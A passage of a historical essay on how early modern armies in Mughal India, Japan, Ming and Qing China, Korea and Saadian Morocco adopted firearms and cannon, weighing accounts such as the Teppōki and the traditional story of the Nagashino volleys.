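Abu'l Fazl, Akbar's official historian, called artillery a lock that secured the throne and a key that opened the way to conquest. He claimed that only the Ottoman lands had as much artillery. Khan thinks these statements are more than rhetoric, but they are hard to check because the Mughal archives were lost when Persian troops wrecked Delhi in 1739 and the British wrecked it again in 1857. According to De la Garza, most of the army's muster rolls and supply requisitions are gone, so nobody can audit Akbar's arsenal as Ágoston audited the Ottoman sultan's.

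Nath doubts that guns did much to help the Mughals capture forts. Indian forts usually stood on hilltops or deep in forests, and central India and the Deccan had few navigable rivers on which to float heavy guns. A Mughal painting of Akbar's siege of Ranthambhor in 1569 shows labourers and bullocks hauling a single cannon up a steep hill. The Mughals took many such forts, but their sieges were slow, and cannon played little part in them.

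Abu'l Fazl's description of guns as a "lock", a means of defence, has better support. While European engineers were lowering their walls, builders in the Deccan made theirs higher and added gun ports and tall platforms. A cannon on such a platform could turn in a full circle and tilt up and down, and the platform's height gave it extra range. The defenders hoped to hit attackers before they got close enough to begin a siege.

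### The case for cavalry

Mughal armies remained mainly cavalry. Troywiki, an online copy of Wikipedia, citing the historian Abdul Hamid Lahori, lists 385,000 cavalry of two kinds and 40,000 musketeers in garrisons for 1647. These are probably paper strengths, and they leave out most of the infantry, but they show that the empire spent mainly on cavalry. Akbar's system of ranks also favored cavalry. From 1596–97 each commander held one number that set his standing and salary and another that set how many cavalrymen he had to bring.

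For the first century or so this was a sound choice. Northern India is a vast plain on which horsemen could outrun and surround men on foot. Matchlockmen without pikes needed carts or ditches for protection. These had taken days to prepare at Panipat and weeks at Khanua, and they helped only if the enemy chose to attack. Babur knew from Hisar that good steppe commanders would refuse to, and Chase sees the same difficulty in using early guns against nomads. The Mughals' main rivals in India also relied heavily on cavalry.

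The historian Jos Gommans concludes that the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries were a "false dawn of gunpowder" in India, because horsemen stayed dominant until the mid-eighteenth century. Nath replies that Gommans looks for European changes, such as massed infantry and bastioned forts, and so misses the changes that did occur. From the 1570s the Mughals used fewer mounted archers and more heavy cavalry, infantry and elephants. The Mughals had hardly any boats when they entered Bengal in 1574, but by 1608 they were fighting there with several hundred, which carried troops and artillery along the rivers while the army marched on the banks. They later used the same method in Assam.

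Nath is right that an army can change a great deal without resembling a Dutch one. But some of Nath's other examples, such as a new theory of kingship and a fashion for battle paintings, have little to do with how well the Mughals fought. Nath also agrees with Gommans that the European changes did not happen in India, and their absence mattered once Indian armies faced opponents who had made them.

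De la Garza believes that the Mughals slowed down because by about 1600 they had no equal in India and no enemy who threatened their survival, so they had less reason to keep improving. Khan (2004), in *Gunpowder and Firearms*, dates the growing obsolescence of their guns from the middle of the seventeenth century and points to the failure of their artillery against the Persians at Qandahar in 1652–53 and at Karnal in 1739. These defeats show that Mughal artillery had fallen behind that of another Asian power as well as Europe's. Large-scale drilling of infantry on European lines began only around the middle of the eighteenth century, and Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs all took it up.

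### Who despised the gun and who used it

In the Nayaka kingdoms of southern India, which the Mughals did not rule in this period, high-ranking warriors fought hand to hand with swords and spears and expected to die that way. When enemies began shooting them from a distance or from behind cover, writers of the time recorded their disgust at a weapon they thought cowardly. Nath reports that these men were slow to adopt firearms and suffered for it. The Bedas and Boyas, peoples of tribal background who had no such code, became skilled with guns and gained political importance.

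Not all Indian elites, or even all southern writers, shared this contempt. One seventeenth-century southern poet gave the god of love a lotus for a gun and moonlight for powder instead of his usual sugar-cane bow. Mughal painters put firearms into portraits of their emperors, and Shaikh Zain had boasted of the matchlocks at Khanua in a letter meant for public reading. Western European nobles had also complained that guns were dishonourable, but their armies adopted guns anyway. Contempt can explain why particular groups lost ground in the south, but not why the Mughals kept so many horsemen.

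The Mughal government could not keep matchlocks from its own subjects, because village smiths could make them, whereas the Ottoman sultans had kept cannon from their frontier lords. Baluchis and Sikhs used matchlocks against imperial troops. Khan connects the spread of muskets among peasants with growing unrest in parts of the countryside and with the empire's decline. Muskets cannot have been the whole cause, because peasants had owned them for generations before the empire began to break up. But they made it more dangerous to collect taxes from a village that did not want to pay.

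## Japan after the Portuguese muskets of 1543

Japanese lords of the sixteenth century relied on foot soldiers, unlike the Mughals, whose armies were mainly mounted. In the 1540s Japan had an emperor and a shogun, or military ruler, in Kyoto, but neither controlled the country. Regional lords, the daimyo, had fought one another for most of the time since 1467. A trading ship brought matchlocks to one of these lords in 1543, and his smiths were making copies within about two years. Many foot soldiers soon carried guns, and in 1575 gunfire won a large battle. The civil wars ended in 1615, and Japan saw very little war for more than two centuries afterwards, though it still had many guns.

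### Two guns at Tanegashima

The fullest account of the first guns is the *Teppōki*, or "Account of Firearms", which the Zen monk Nanpo Bunshi wrote in 1606 for the family that ruled Tanegashima, an island south of Kyushu. *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan* (Murai 2002) translates the main passages. In Bunshi's account, a large ship anchored off the island with more than a hundred strangers on board. Nobody could understand them, but a Chinese passenger explained by writing in the sand with a stick that they were traders. Two of their leaders showed the island's young lord, Tokitaka, a heavy tube two or three feet long and shot a small white target with it. Tokitaka bought two of these guns at a very high price and had a retainer learn to mix the powder.

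Tokitaka also told his skilled blacksmiths to copy the two guns. After months of work they got the shape nearly right, but they did not know how to close the breech, the end of the barrel next to the shooter's face. A badly closed breech can kill the shooter. The next year another foreign ship brought a blacksmith who taught an islander named Kinbyōe Kiyosada how to close it, though the *Teppōki* does not describe the method. Once they knew the method, the islanders made several dozen guns in about a year.

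Bunshi wrote the *Teppōki* sixty years later for a family that wanted the credit, and Portuguese writers put the first visit to Japan in 1542, the date Murai prefers. But Tsumura (2024), in *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day*, points out that the *Teppōki* gives the ship's arrival both a date and a day-name from the traditional sixty-day cycle. In that century, the two matched only in 1543, and Bunshi could not have known this without a record from that year. This is strong evidence for 1543 and for the outline of the first visit, but weaker evidence for the story of the foreign smith, who came a year later.

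The guns the Portuguese brought to Japan in 1543 were probably not European. Tokoro Shōkichi, a firearms expert whom Tsumura cites, found that the firing mechanism of Tanegashima guns resembled those of guns from Malacca and Java, not those from Spain or Portugal. The Portuguese had held Malacca since 1511, so their traders could easily have bought them there.

Japan had seen gunpowder weapons before 1543. Mongol invaders used bombs there in the late 1200s. *Oda Nobunaga, Guns, and Early Modern Warfare in Japan* (Varley, 2007) lists several later cases. An official from the Ryukyu Islands startled people in Kyoto by firing a gun in 1466, and an army used a "fire spear", probably a kind of handgun, in 1468. A monk gave a lord in eastern Japan a gun from China in 1510. The records do not make clear what these weapons were like, and there is no sign that Japanese smiths copied them in large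 numbers.

### Why guns spread so fast

According to MLIT, Japan's transport and tourism ministry, the shogun received one of the new guns and sent it to the smiths of Kunitomo, a village near Lake Biwa, with orders to copy it. *Kunitomo*, in the Japanese Wiki Corpus, reports a tradition that they started in 1544. Smiths at the port of Sakai and the temple town of Negoro are said to have been making guns by 1545. These dates look too early, since by Bunshi's account the smiths of Tanegashima had only just learned to close a barrel. Kunitomo's own chronicle is unreliable on dates, because it puts the arrival of the guns in 1539.

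MLIT's *Lock, Stock, and Barrel* reports that workshops in many regions were producing hundreds of muskets by the 1550s. Kunitomo had more than 1,000 craftspeople at its peak and may have made a third of the Japanese matchlocks that survive. The claim in some popular histories that Japan came to own more guns than any country in Europe is probably an exaggeration, and no count of national production supports it.

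Guns also took longer to reach some regions than the legend suggests. The *Teppōki* says that a storm drove a ship ashore in eastern Japan in the mid-1540s, and that a Tanegashima retainer on board taught the local people to shoot. Murai doubts this, because no other source mentions the man and the first recorded use of guns in that region dates from the 1560s. Even if guns arrived there only in the 1560s, they had spread across a country in civil war in about twenty years, which is fast for a new weapon.

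The civil wars made lords eager to buy guns, since a daimyo without them might soon face a neighbour who had them. No central government was strong enough to keep guns to itself. Smugglers already linked Japan with China and Siam, and their cargoes included saltpetre. Japan also had no nomads on its borders, and Chase argues that this is why it took to early guns more readily than China or India.

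Japanese craftsmen already had most of the necessary skills. Swordsmiths had been forging good steel for centuries, and gunmaking was easy to divide among specialists: a blacksmith forged the barrel, a woodworker carved the stock, and a third man built the lock, or firing mechanism. Once the smiths had worked out how to make the breech, a workshop could take on more workers.

Japan also had men to use the guns. Its armies already recruited peasants as infantry, and a peasant could learn to fire a musket more readily than he could learn archery. These armies also fought largely at a distance. According to the historian Suzuki Masaya's figures for 1501–60, cited by Varley, arrows, stones and other missiles caused 75 per cent of recorded wounds, while spears and swords caused 23 per cent. Suzuki concludes that guns continued this way of fighting rather than revolutionising it. Varley finds this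 too narrow, because guns also hit harder and led commanders to organise and discipline their men.

### Nagashino, 1575

Oda Nobunaga, a daimyo from central Japan, entered Kyoto in 1568 and began forcing the other lords under his rule. In 1575 his rival Takeda Katsuyori besieged Nagashino, a fort belonging to Nobunaga's ally Tokugawa Ieyasu. The allies marched to relieve it but stopped in a valley to the west, where they built wooden palisades along a ridge. Before dawn one of their detachments reached the fort and drove off the besiegers. Katsuyori then attacked the ridge, although the allies had more than twice as many men.

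In the traditional story, Nobunaga had 3,000 gunners behind the palisades in three ranks of 1,000. The ranks fired in rotation, and the Takeda cavalry rode into continuous fire. Parker repeated this version in *The Military Revolution* and noted that the rotating volleys put Japan some twenty years ahead of Europe. Kurosawa Akira filmed the battle in much the same way in *Kagemusha*.

Varley traces the story to Oze Hoan's romanticised seventeenth-century life of Nobunaga, which was easy to read, very popular and copied by later writers. In 1910 the Japanese army's General Staff put Hoan's account of the battle into its official history of Japanese warfare. But Hoan had based his book on an earlier chronicle by Ōta Gyūichi, who had served Nobunaga as an archer and later as an administrator. Ōta writes that Nobunaga and Ieyasu had 1,000 guns, and that the Takeda attacked in five waves and lost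 most of the men in each to gunfire, but he does not mention volleys.

The cavalry charge is also doubtful. Ōta describes the Takeda as skilled horsemen who rode in the battle, but Suzuki estimates that less than a tenth of their army was mounted. The Takeda also used guns, though they could not get enough of them.

Jeroen Lamers, a biographer of Nobunaga quoted in Weapons and Warfare, also objects that Nobunaga had little time to teach the gunners a complicated drill, because many of them belonged to his captains and joined him only a few days before the battle. The military historian Stephen Turnbull still supports the traditional view.

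Nobunaga may not have needed rotating ranks. Hoffman roughly estimates that a European matchlock of about 1600 managed one successful shot every two minutes. At that rate, Nobunaga's 1,000 guns would have fired about eight shots a second along a two-kilometre front. Firing in rotation would have spaced these shots more evenly but not increased their number. The palisades mattered more, because they held the attackers within range while men reloaded, much as Babur's carts had done at Panipat. Like Babur, Nobunaga also had to get his enemy to attack first.

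Ōta's silence does not prove that there were no volleys. He mentions only guns on the allied side, yet nobody supposes that 1,000 gunners fought there without spearmen or archers. The gunners may have taken turns firing within small groups. Painted screens of late sixteenth-century battles show uniformed gunners firing together, which Varley takes as a sign of discipline, but painters often made such screens long after the event. Another essay on Weapons and Warfare claims that the Ikkō-ikki, armed leagues of Buddhist believers, fired volleys at Nobunaga's men in 1570, but this claim needs the same caution as the story of Nagashino. The evidence shows that by 1575 Japanese commanders could mass a thousand guns behind field defences and win with them, but not that they invented the rotating volley before the Dutch.

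Japanese commanders had certainly reorganised their armies. Nobunaga was among the first to sort his men into separate units of gunners, archers and spearmen, so that the other two could protect the gunners while they reloaded. His campaigns lasted for months, so full-time soldiers increasingly replaced peasants, who had to go home for the harvest. In a little over thirty years, Japan had gone from its first Portuguese guns to an army organised partly around guns. Its smiths had learned to make them long before its armies used them in large numbers.

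### Guns under the Tokugawa

Nobunaga died in 1582. His general Toyotomi Hideyoshi finished unifying the country in 1590 and from 1592 sent armies with many gunners to invade Korea. Tokugawa Ieyasu took power after Hideyoshi and founded a line of shoguns that ruled from 1603 to the 1860s. After Ieyasu destroyed the last rival army at Osaka in 1615, large wars stopped.

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for over 200 years after 1637 and went back to the sword. The book appealed to people who hoped that the world might give up nuclear weapons, and both sides of the American gun control debate have cited it.

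The Tokugawa restricted gunmaking. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy, repeats the usual account that in 1607 the government ordered makers of guns and powder to move to Nagahama, the district around Kunitomo, and to get official approval for every order. A commissioner approved almost none except the shogun's own, and the government paid smiths to stay idle. In 1673 the government's standing order was for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. That averages fewer than 200 guns a year, little work for a trade that had once employed over 1,000 people in one village. These figures come from a blog and cover only the shogun's purchases.

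Historians of Japan reject the rest of Perrin's story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, whose title adds only a question mark to Perrin's, summarises their research. Hideyoshi's "sword hunt" of 1588 listed firearms among the weapons that peasants had to surrender, but his officials mainly wanted to stop peasants carrying swords, the mark of a warrior. Villagers kept guns to shoot the boars and deer that ate their crops. Local records give many counts:

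| Place | Year | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Villages in the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Villages in the Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | Over 1,000 among villagers, 200 among warriors |
| Shiiba mountain villages (955 households in 1745) | 1745 | 436 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |

These are scattered local counts, and some come from hunting country. But Samurai Archives gives estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any one time.

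Villagers knew how to use guns. When peasants around Shimabara and Amakusa rebelled in 1637, the government needed cannon and some 120,000 men to defeat them. Enomoto suggests this was partly because so many of the rebels were practised hunters. The lord of one of the rebel districts confiscated 324 guns from the survivors, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

This suggests that the government did not greatly fear guns in peasant hands. It relied on registration and left much of the daily control to the villages. One village refused to renew a man's gun permission because it thought him selfish, and gave his gun to someone more trustworthy. Peasants also brought guns to protests against their lords, but they fired them as signals, not at people, and the lords generally did not shoot at them either.

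Perrin's other explanation, that warriors despised the gun, does not fit their behaviour. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes shooting schools, full arsenals, and guns in the wedding and funeral processions of the shogun's family. Marksmanship became a recognised martial art. Lauro agrees that gun production and military technology declined, and attributes this to the absence of war, government restrictions, and limited contact with foreigners.

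Japan kept the skills that people still used. Hunters practised their aim, and Kunitomo smiths took turns maintaining the guns in the shogun's castle. But nobody had to command thousands of gunners in battle, and no enemy took advantage of Japan's old designs. Dutch traders gave the shogun a dozen flintlock pistols in 1636, so the government knew of a better mechanism, and its gunsmiths could probably have copied it, but it had no pressing reason to pay for the change. In the 1820s a Dutch resident, Johannes van Overmeer Fischer, watched the governor of Nagasaki's hunting party march past with many matchlocks, their cords already burning. The French army had switched to flintlocks more than a century earlier. Takashima Shūhan, a samurai from Nagasaki, started importing flintlocks from the Netherlands only in the 1840s, when European warships had begun to worry the Japanese.

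## China and Korea from the 1520s to the 1680s

China had used guns for more than two centuries when Portuguese ships reached its southern coast in the 1510s. Gunpowder weapons had helped bring the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) to power, and in 1407 the Yongle emperor set up a Firearms Division to make guns and train soldiers to use them. In a chapter of *Global Military Transformations*, Kenneth Swope cites an estimate that about 10 per cent of early Ming troops had firearms, though the ideal was 30 per cent. The army had roughly two million men on its rolls, so 10 per cent would be about 200,000 gunners.

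The Ming were already learning from foreigners. Yongle's armies invaded Vietnam in 1406 and brought back Le Trung, a captive who made weapons and explosives for the emperor. By some accounts, Vietnamese specialists formed the core of the new division, and some historians concluded that China had learned about firearms from Vietnam. *Chinese Military Technology and Dai Viet* (Sun 2003) argues that the Vietnamese had acquired gunpowder technology from the Ming, starting in the late 1300s. Both accounts can be true if the Vietnamese improved a Chinese weapon and the Ming then adopted the improved version.

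### Swivel guns from Portuguese ships

The first Portuguese visitors quarrelled with officials in Guangdong, and Ming fleets drove them off in 1521 and 1522. The Chinese captured some Portuguese swivel guns, small cannon that turned on a pivot, and called them *folangji*, from a word for "Franks", or Europeans.

Most cannon of the time loaded from the muzzle. A *folangji* had an opening at the rear, into which the gunner dropped a metal chamber shaped like a beer mug and already packed with powder. He wedged it tight, fired, pulled it out and put in another. With several chambers loaded in advance, he could fire far faster than the crew of an ordinary cannon. The joint between chamber and barrel leaked gas, which reduced the force of the shot.

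A local official found Chinese men working on the Portuguese ships who knew how to make these guns, and by 1524 a government workshop in Nanjing was casting copies. Ming foundry workers had cast bronze for generations, so they needed only the design. By about 1530 the government was sending the guns to forts on the northern frontier, where Mongol raiders came close enough for rapid fire to matter more than range.

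### Matchlocks and Qi Jiguang

Matchlocks reached China through smuggling and piracy. In 1548 Ming troops raided Shuangyu, an island port off Zhejiang where Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese smugglers traded, and captured matchlocks and men who could make them. In 1558 the government ordered 10,000 matchlocks.

Ming soldiers were often ill suited to adopting a new weapon. Military households had to supply the army with one man in each generation, and he was supposed to feed himself by farming army land. According to Swope, soldiers paid five to ten times the normal tax on this land. Many deserted, and between the mid-fifteenth and mid-sixteenth centuries the government came to rely more on hired troops.

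Qi Jiguang, a general fighting pirates on the southeast coast, picked and trained his own paid force. He divided his men by weapon so that spearmen and shield-bearers could protect the gunners, and he put the steps for loading a matchlock into a song for his peasant recruits. He also taught his musketeers to fire in volleys and to countermarch. His first manual appeared in 1560, more than thirty years before Willem Lodewijk wrote to Maurice about the same idea. Qi's text is sometimes vague, which Swope attributes to Qi leaving out what Chinese drillmasters already knew. The manual is still better evidence for early volley fire than anything from Nagashino, because Qi wrote it for his own troops.

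Qi later moved to the northern frontier, where he mounted guns on carts to fight the Mongols. Swope cites these carts as evidence against Chase's argument about nomadic enemies. They do show that the Ming wanted guns on the steppe frontier, but like Babur's carts at Panipat, they were useful only if the horsemen attacked.

Qi's methods depended on one commander keeping the same men together for years. Many officials disliked this because they wanted soldiers loyal to the dynasty rather than to a general. The Ming therefore had some very well-drilled troops but many poor ones.

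### The Japanese invasion of Korea

Korea had used cannon since the fourteenth century, but its army relied on archers and cavalry. In 1589 envoys from the Japanese island of Tsushima gave the Korean court a few muskets, and officials put them in storage. In 1592 Hideyoshi's army landed and took the capital, Seoul, within a month.

King Sŏnjo blamed the defeats entirely on firearms. His chief minister, Yu Sŏngnyong, also noticed how well the Japanese combined their musketeers with swordsmen and pikemen. *Big Heads, Bird Guns and Gunpowder Bellicosity* (Kang 2013) gives figures that support Yu, since only about a fifth of the Japanese soldiers carried muskets. The Japanese also had no advantage at sea, where Korean warships carried better cannon and threatened their supply lines. The Ming army that came to Korea's aid brought guns much larger than any the Japanese had.

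Korea changed its army during the war. In 1593 Sŏnjo ordered his officers to keep Japanese captives alive so that they could teach Korean craftsmen to make muskets and powder. Some Japanese defected. One, who took the name Kim Ch'ungsŏn, taught gunmaking, while others taught swordsmanship and played the enemy in exercises. The Koreans studied infantry tactics in Qi Jiguang's manuals and watched Chinese troops who had trained by them.

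In the same year, Sŏnjo founded the Military Training Agency, Korea's first professional standing force. It took men from every social class, paid them salaries and kept them in the capital all year, whereas other soldiers served in rotation and went home to farm. It grew from 500 men to 2,000 by the end of the war in 1598 and 6,350 in 1658. In 1594, 54 per cent of its soldiers were musketeers. The next year, Sŏnjo gave the musketeers thirty horses after watching them outshoot the archers. Some of the archers left the army in humiliation.

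Provincial troops changed almost as quickly, at least in the northwest, where musketeers made up 53 per cent of the P'yŏngan army in 1596. They fought beside archers and men with swords or spears, an arrangement the Koreans took from Qi. In a Korean manual whose earliest known copy dates from 1684, the musketeers wait until the enemy is within a hundred steps. A trumpet then signals them to fire, either all together or in five volleys.

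Korea went from having a few muskets in storage to making its own and reorganising its army in about seven years. It had the great advantage of being able to get muskets from the invading Japanese and learn drill from its Ming Chinese allies.

Paying for the new army was harder. The agency took a quarter of the Ministry of Finance's budget in 1595 and as much as two-thirds by the late seventeenth century. From 1602 the government collected an extra tax in rice to support the agency. Kang calls these changes a "military revolution", but an incomplete one, since Korea did not rebuild its fortresses on the European pattern and its landed elite resisted tax reform. The three main armies of the capital grew to about 46,000 men by 1680, but after that Korea had no major war to justify maintaining them.

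### How the Manchus got heavy cannon

The Manchus, a people from the forests and plains northeast of China, began to conquer Ming territory in 1618. At Sarhu in 1619 their cavalry destroyed several Ming columns one after another. They also destroyed a Korean force that included thousands of musketeers, because Korean infantry, despite their drill, were still vulnerable in the open.

The Ming looked for heavier guns. Dutch and English ships carried long cannon whose thick walls around the powder let them take a larger charge than a *folangji* and throw a heavy ball much farther. The Chinese called them "red barbarian" cannon, after their name for the Dutch. Xu Guangqi, an official who had converted to Christianity, arranged to buy some from Macao, the Portuguese settlement on the south coast. Officials in Guangdong salvaged others from wrecked European ships. Portuguese gunners came north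 to teach, and Jesuit missionaries, who had won favour at court through their mathematics and astronomy, helped explain how to cast and aim the guns. Chinese founders were soon making their own.

In 1626 the Manchu ruler Nurhaci attacked Ningyuan, a walled town on the road to Beijing. Its commander, Yuan Chonghuan, had mounted eleven of the new cannon on the walls, and they killed many of the Manchus as they crowded forward. It was Nurhaci's first serious defeat. He withdrew and died later that year.

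His son Hong Taiji set out to acquire the same weapon. The Manchus had few gunfounders, but they ruled many Chinese, and in a raid through the Great Wall in 1629–30 they captured men who could cast cannon. In 1631, five years after Ningyuan, these founders made the first Manchu "red barbarian" guns. Hong Taiji used them that autumn to knock down the outlying forts at the siege of Dalinghe, but the town itself surrendered because of hunger.

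The best Ming artillery was at Dengzhou, a port in Shandong. Its governor, Sun Yuanhua, another Christian, had gathered cannon, crews and Portuguese instructors there. Late in 1631 he sent the officer Kong Youde to fight the Manchus. Kong's men were cold and hungry, and mutinied on the march. They turned back and took Dengzhou, and the Portuguese captain and several of his gunners died in the fighting. A Ming army besieged the rebels for about a year. In 1633 Kong escaped by sea and joined Hong Taiji with thousands of followers, including trained artillerymen and their cannon.

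The defection gave the Manchus the benefit of years of Portuguese training. The Ming lost that expertise because they failed to feed and pay their soldiers. According to Swope, Korean captives also made firearms for the Manchus. Hong Taiji organised his Chinese gunners into their own units under officers such as Kong. The Manchus thus acquired modern artillery while they themselves continued to fight mainly as mounted archers.

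Hong Taiji gave his dynasty the name Qing in 1636. The Ming still had more and better firearms in some places, and Johann Adam Schall von Bell, a German Jesuit, was casting cannon for them in Beijing as late as 1642. But Chinese rebels reached the capital in 1644, and its garrison scattered. The Qing then drove out the rebels and took the city. Ming loyalists in the southwest outgunned the Qing for years afterwards but were eventually defeated.

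### Korean musketeers against cavalry

In the winter of 1636–37 Hong Taiji invaded Korea. His horsemen rode past the strong forts on the northwestern border and trapped King Injo in the mountain fortress of Namhan. Provincial armies marched to rescue the king.

One force of 5,000 men from P'yŏngan met about 6,000 Manchus at Kimhwa and formed two camps behind wooden barricades. The Manchus rode around a mountain, attacked one camp from the rear and destroyed it. In the other, on a wooded hill, the commander Yu Lim made his musketeers hold their fire until the riders were within ten steps. His men beat off attacks until sunset. Korean writers claimed that fewer than a tenth of the Manchus survived, which is hard to believe, but the Manchus did retreat.

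At Kwanggyo Mountain, another 2,000 Koreans held off perhaps 5,000 Manchus for two days and shot a general off his horse, but had to leave when they ran out of powder and food. Injo surrendered before either Korean army could reach him. Kang concludes that Korean tactics were sound but that the war came before the supply of guns and powder was reliable. Yu's men also had the advantage of a hill and barricades, and they were lucky that the Manchus chose to attack them.

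After the surrender, Korea had to supply Hong Taiji with troops. He used Korean musketeers against the Ming at Jinzhou in 1641, and his successors sent for them when facing an enemy with better muskets.

### The Amur, 1654 and 1658

Russian Cossacks, who were frontier soldiers and adventurers in search of furs and food, reached the Amur River in 1643 and began to take grain and tribute from the peoples along it. In 1652 about 2,000 Qing soldiers attacked them in their fort at Achansk and broke through the wall with siege guns, but the Russians drove them back. Yerofey Khabarov, the Cossack leader, claimed to have killed 700 men and lost ten. He probably exaggerated, but the Qing executed their own commander after the defeat.

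His replacement, Sarhuda, asked Korea for musketeers. In 1654 a hundred of them, under Pyŏn Kŭp, joined a Qing fleet that met 370 Cossacks under Onufriy Stepanov on the Sungari, a tributary of the Amur. The Russians had larger boats and won the first exchange of fire. Pyŏn then persuaded Sarhuda to put men in trenches on the high bank, and the Koreans fired down from there until the Cossacks withdrew.

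The next year, a Qing army of 10,000 with fifteen cannon besieged Stepanov at Kumarsk, where he had built earth walls with projecting bastions and a ditch. The besiegers could not get in and left when their food ran out. Sarhuda decided to fight on the water again. In 1657 he put 600 Chinese craftsmen to work building ships, and by the following summer he had a fleet of 52 with 50 cannon.

Korea sent 200 musketeers this time. Their commander, Sin Yu, recorded their target practice in his diary. The target was 1.6 metres tall and 10 centimetres wide, and they hit it with about a quarter of their shots at 72 metres. Kang calculates that 66 per cent would have hit a target 30 centimetres wide, roughly the width of a man. The calculation is correct if the shots followed a bell curve, but the result is remarkably good compared with those of the Graz tests. Sin may have had unusually good guns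 and closely fitting bullets, or he may have exaggerated his men's accuracy. By his account, few of the Qing musketeers who joined the practice hit the target at all. He wrote that the Manchus would be like a tiger with wings if they ever learned to shoot.

In June 1658 the allies caught Stepanov's fleet near where the Sungari joins the Amur. Their cannon, muskets and arrows drove many of the Cossacks off their boats. The Koreans were about to burn the boats when Sarhuda, who wanted them as booty, ordered a halt. Cossacks hiding on board then opened fire and killed seven Koreans and many Qing soldiers. Sarhuda finally allowed fire arrows, which destroyed seven of the boats. Stepanov and about 220 of his men died.

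*Big Heads and Buddhist Demons* (2014) credits the Korean musketeers with outgunning the Cossacks. The Koreans clearly mattered, above all in 1654. But in 1658 they were only 200 of the 1,400 men in a force that had dozens of cannon, and Stepanov had only about 500 men. The ships from Sarhuda's shipyard probably did as much to win that battle as Korean marksmanship.

Sin Yu begged Sarhuda for weeks before he was allowed to take home one Russian flintlock. Korean smiths had already copied the muskets of Dutch sailors shipwrecked in 1653. Kang thinks these were also flintlocks, though the records do not describe them. The matchlock remained the usual Korean gun for another two centuries. King Hyojong had hoped to raise 100,000 gunners to attack the Qing, but he died in 1659, and the court cut military spending.

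### Fort Zeelandia

The Dutch East India Company ruled part of Taiwan from Fort Zeelandia, on a sandbar off the southwest coast. In April 1661 Zheng Chenggong, a Ming loyalist whom Europeans called Koxinga, landed nearby with about 25,000 men. He needed a new base because the Qing were driving him off the mainland. The Dutch had little more than a thousand soldiers.

Captain Thomas Pedel marched out with 240 musketeers, expecting the Chinese to run at the first volley. Zheng's men, many of them wearing iron armour and armed with bows, kept their ranks and kept advancing while another group attacked from behind. Some of the Dutch threw away their muskets and ran. The Chinese won because they were more disciplined, and Pedel and about half of his men were killed.

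The Dutch had better ships. European warships carried rows of heavy cannon that fired through ports low in their sides, and their hulls were strong enough to bear the weight and recoil, while Chinese war junks had fewer and lighter guns. Four Dutch vessels fought about sixty junks and sank several before the largest Dutch ship, the *Hector*, blew up. A big ship fighting many small ones in shallow water could easily run aground or catch fire. Zheng's father had beaten a Dutch squadron with fire ships in 1633.

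Dutch ships could also sail closer to the wind. Zheng had arrived when the monsoon should have kept any ship from carrying the news south to the Company's headquarters at Batavia, on Java. A small Dutch ship, the *Maria*, reached Batavia against the wind in about seven weeks, and a relief fleet appeared in August, months before Zheng could have expected one. The fleet then attacked his junks in the shallow bay and lost two ships.

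Zheng had the most trouble with Zeelandia itself. In May he placed 28 cannon in front of it and opened fire, expecting a quick surrender. Guns on the fort's corner bastions hit his batteries from several sides at once and killed hundreds of his men. He then tried to starve the garrison into surrender. In December a sergeant named Hans Jurgen Radis, who had fought in European wars, deserted to him and pointed out that a small redoubt on a nearby hill overlooked the fort. Zheng built protected batteries around the redoubt and wrecked it in one day in January 1662. The Dutch surrendered on 1 February.

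The siege had lasted nine months, although the Chinese outnumbered the defenders by more than twenty to one. Their cannon could smash European walls, but the besiegers did not at first know where to place them. Radis could teach them this in a few conversations, much as Kong Youde had brought Portuguese gunnery to the Manchus.

### Albazin

The Qing took Taiwan from Zheng's grandson in 1683. The Kangxi emperor was then free to deal with the Russians, who had returned to the Amur and fortified Albazin. He had plenty of artillery because the Flemish Jesuit Ferdinand Verbiest had cast hundreds of cannon for him during a civil war in the 1670s. In June 1685 about 3,000 Qing troops bombarded Albazin and heaped firewood against its timber walls. The roughly 450 Russians inside had only three cannon and surrendered within days. Kangxi's commander let them go, burned the fort and went home without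 leaving a garrison.

The Russians came back before winter. Afanasy Beyton, a Prussian-born officer in Russian service, helped build a new fort with thick earth walls, and about 800 men held it when the Qing returned in July 1686. This time, cannon and assaults failed. The Qing surrounded the fort with their own earthworks and waited while scurvy and hunger killed most of the defenders. Fewer than a hundred were alive when Kangxi suspended the siege at the end of the year to let the two governments negotiate.

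A Russian earthwork on the Amur had delayed the Qing, as Dutch bastions on Taiwan had delayed Zheng, but in both places the Europeans were too far from home to bring in enough men and food. Under the Treaty of Nerchinsk in 1689, Russia gave up Albazin and the Amur valley in return for trade with China. The Qing did not fight another major war with a European power until 1839, when Britain had a large military advantage.

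## Morocco's gunpowder army and the conquest of Songhay in 1591

Captives and deserters like those who brought European gunnery to the Manchus became the core of Morocco's army. The Saadians, a family from the southern Draa valley who claimed descent from the Prophet Muhammad, won the country in the first half of the sixteenth century while fighting Portuguese garrisons on its coast. In 1591 a few thousand of their soldiers crossed the Sahara and defeated Songhay, the largest state in West Africa, whose army had no firearms.

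### Cannon, exiles and renegades

Portugal took Ceuta in 1415 and then built forts along the Atlantic coast. From 1511 the Saadians fought both the Portuguese and the Wattasids, the older dynasty at Fez. According to El Fasi (2021), in *Le Maroc*, sugar helped cause this war and paid for part of it. Muhammad al-Shaykh, the Saadian governor of the southern Sous region, had expanded its cane fields, but the Portuguese at Agadir controlled sugar exports. He besieged Agadir with artillery in 1541, and his guns took six months to open a breach. After the town fell, Portugal also gave up Safi and Azemmour but kept Mazagan, which had new Italian-style bastions. Al-Shaykh's son attacked Mazagan in 1562 with 24 guns, ten of them heavy, but failed to take it.

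The Saadians feared the Ottomans, who ruled neighbouring Algiers, at least as much as they feared the Portuguese. Al-Shaykh took Fez in 1554 and planned a joint attack on Algiers with Spain. In 1557 an officer of his guard who was in Ottoman pay murdered him.

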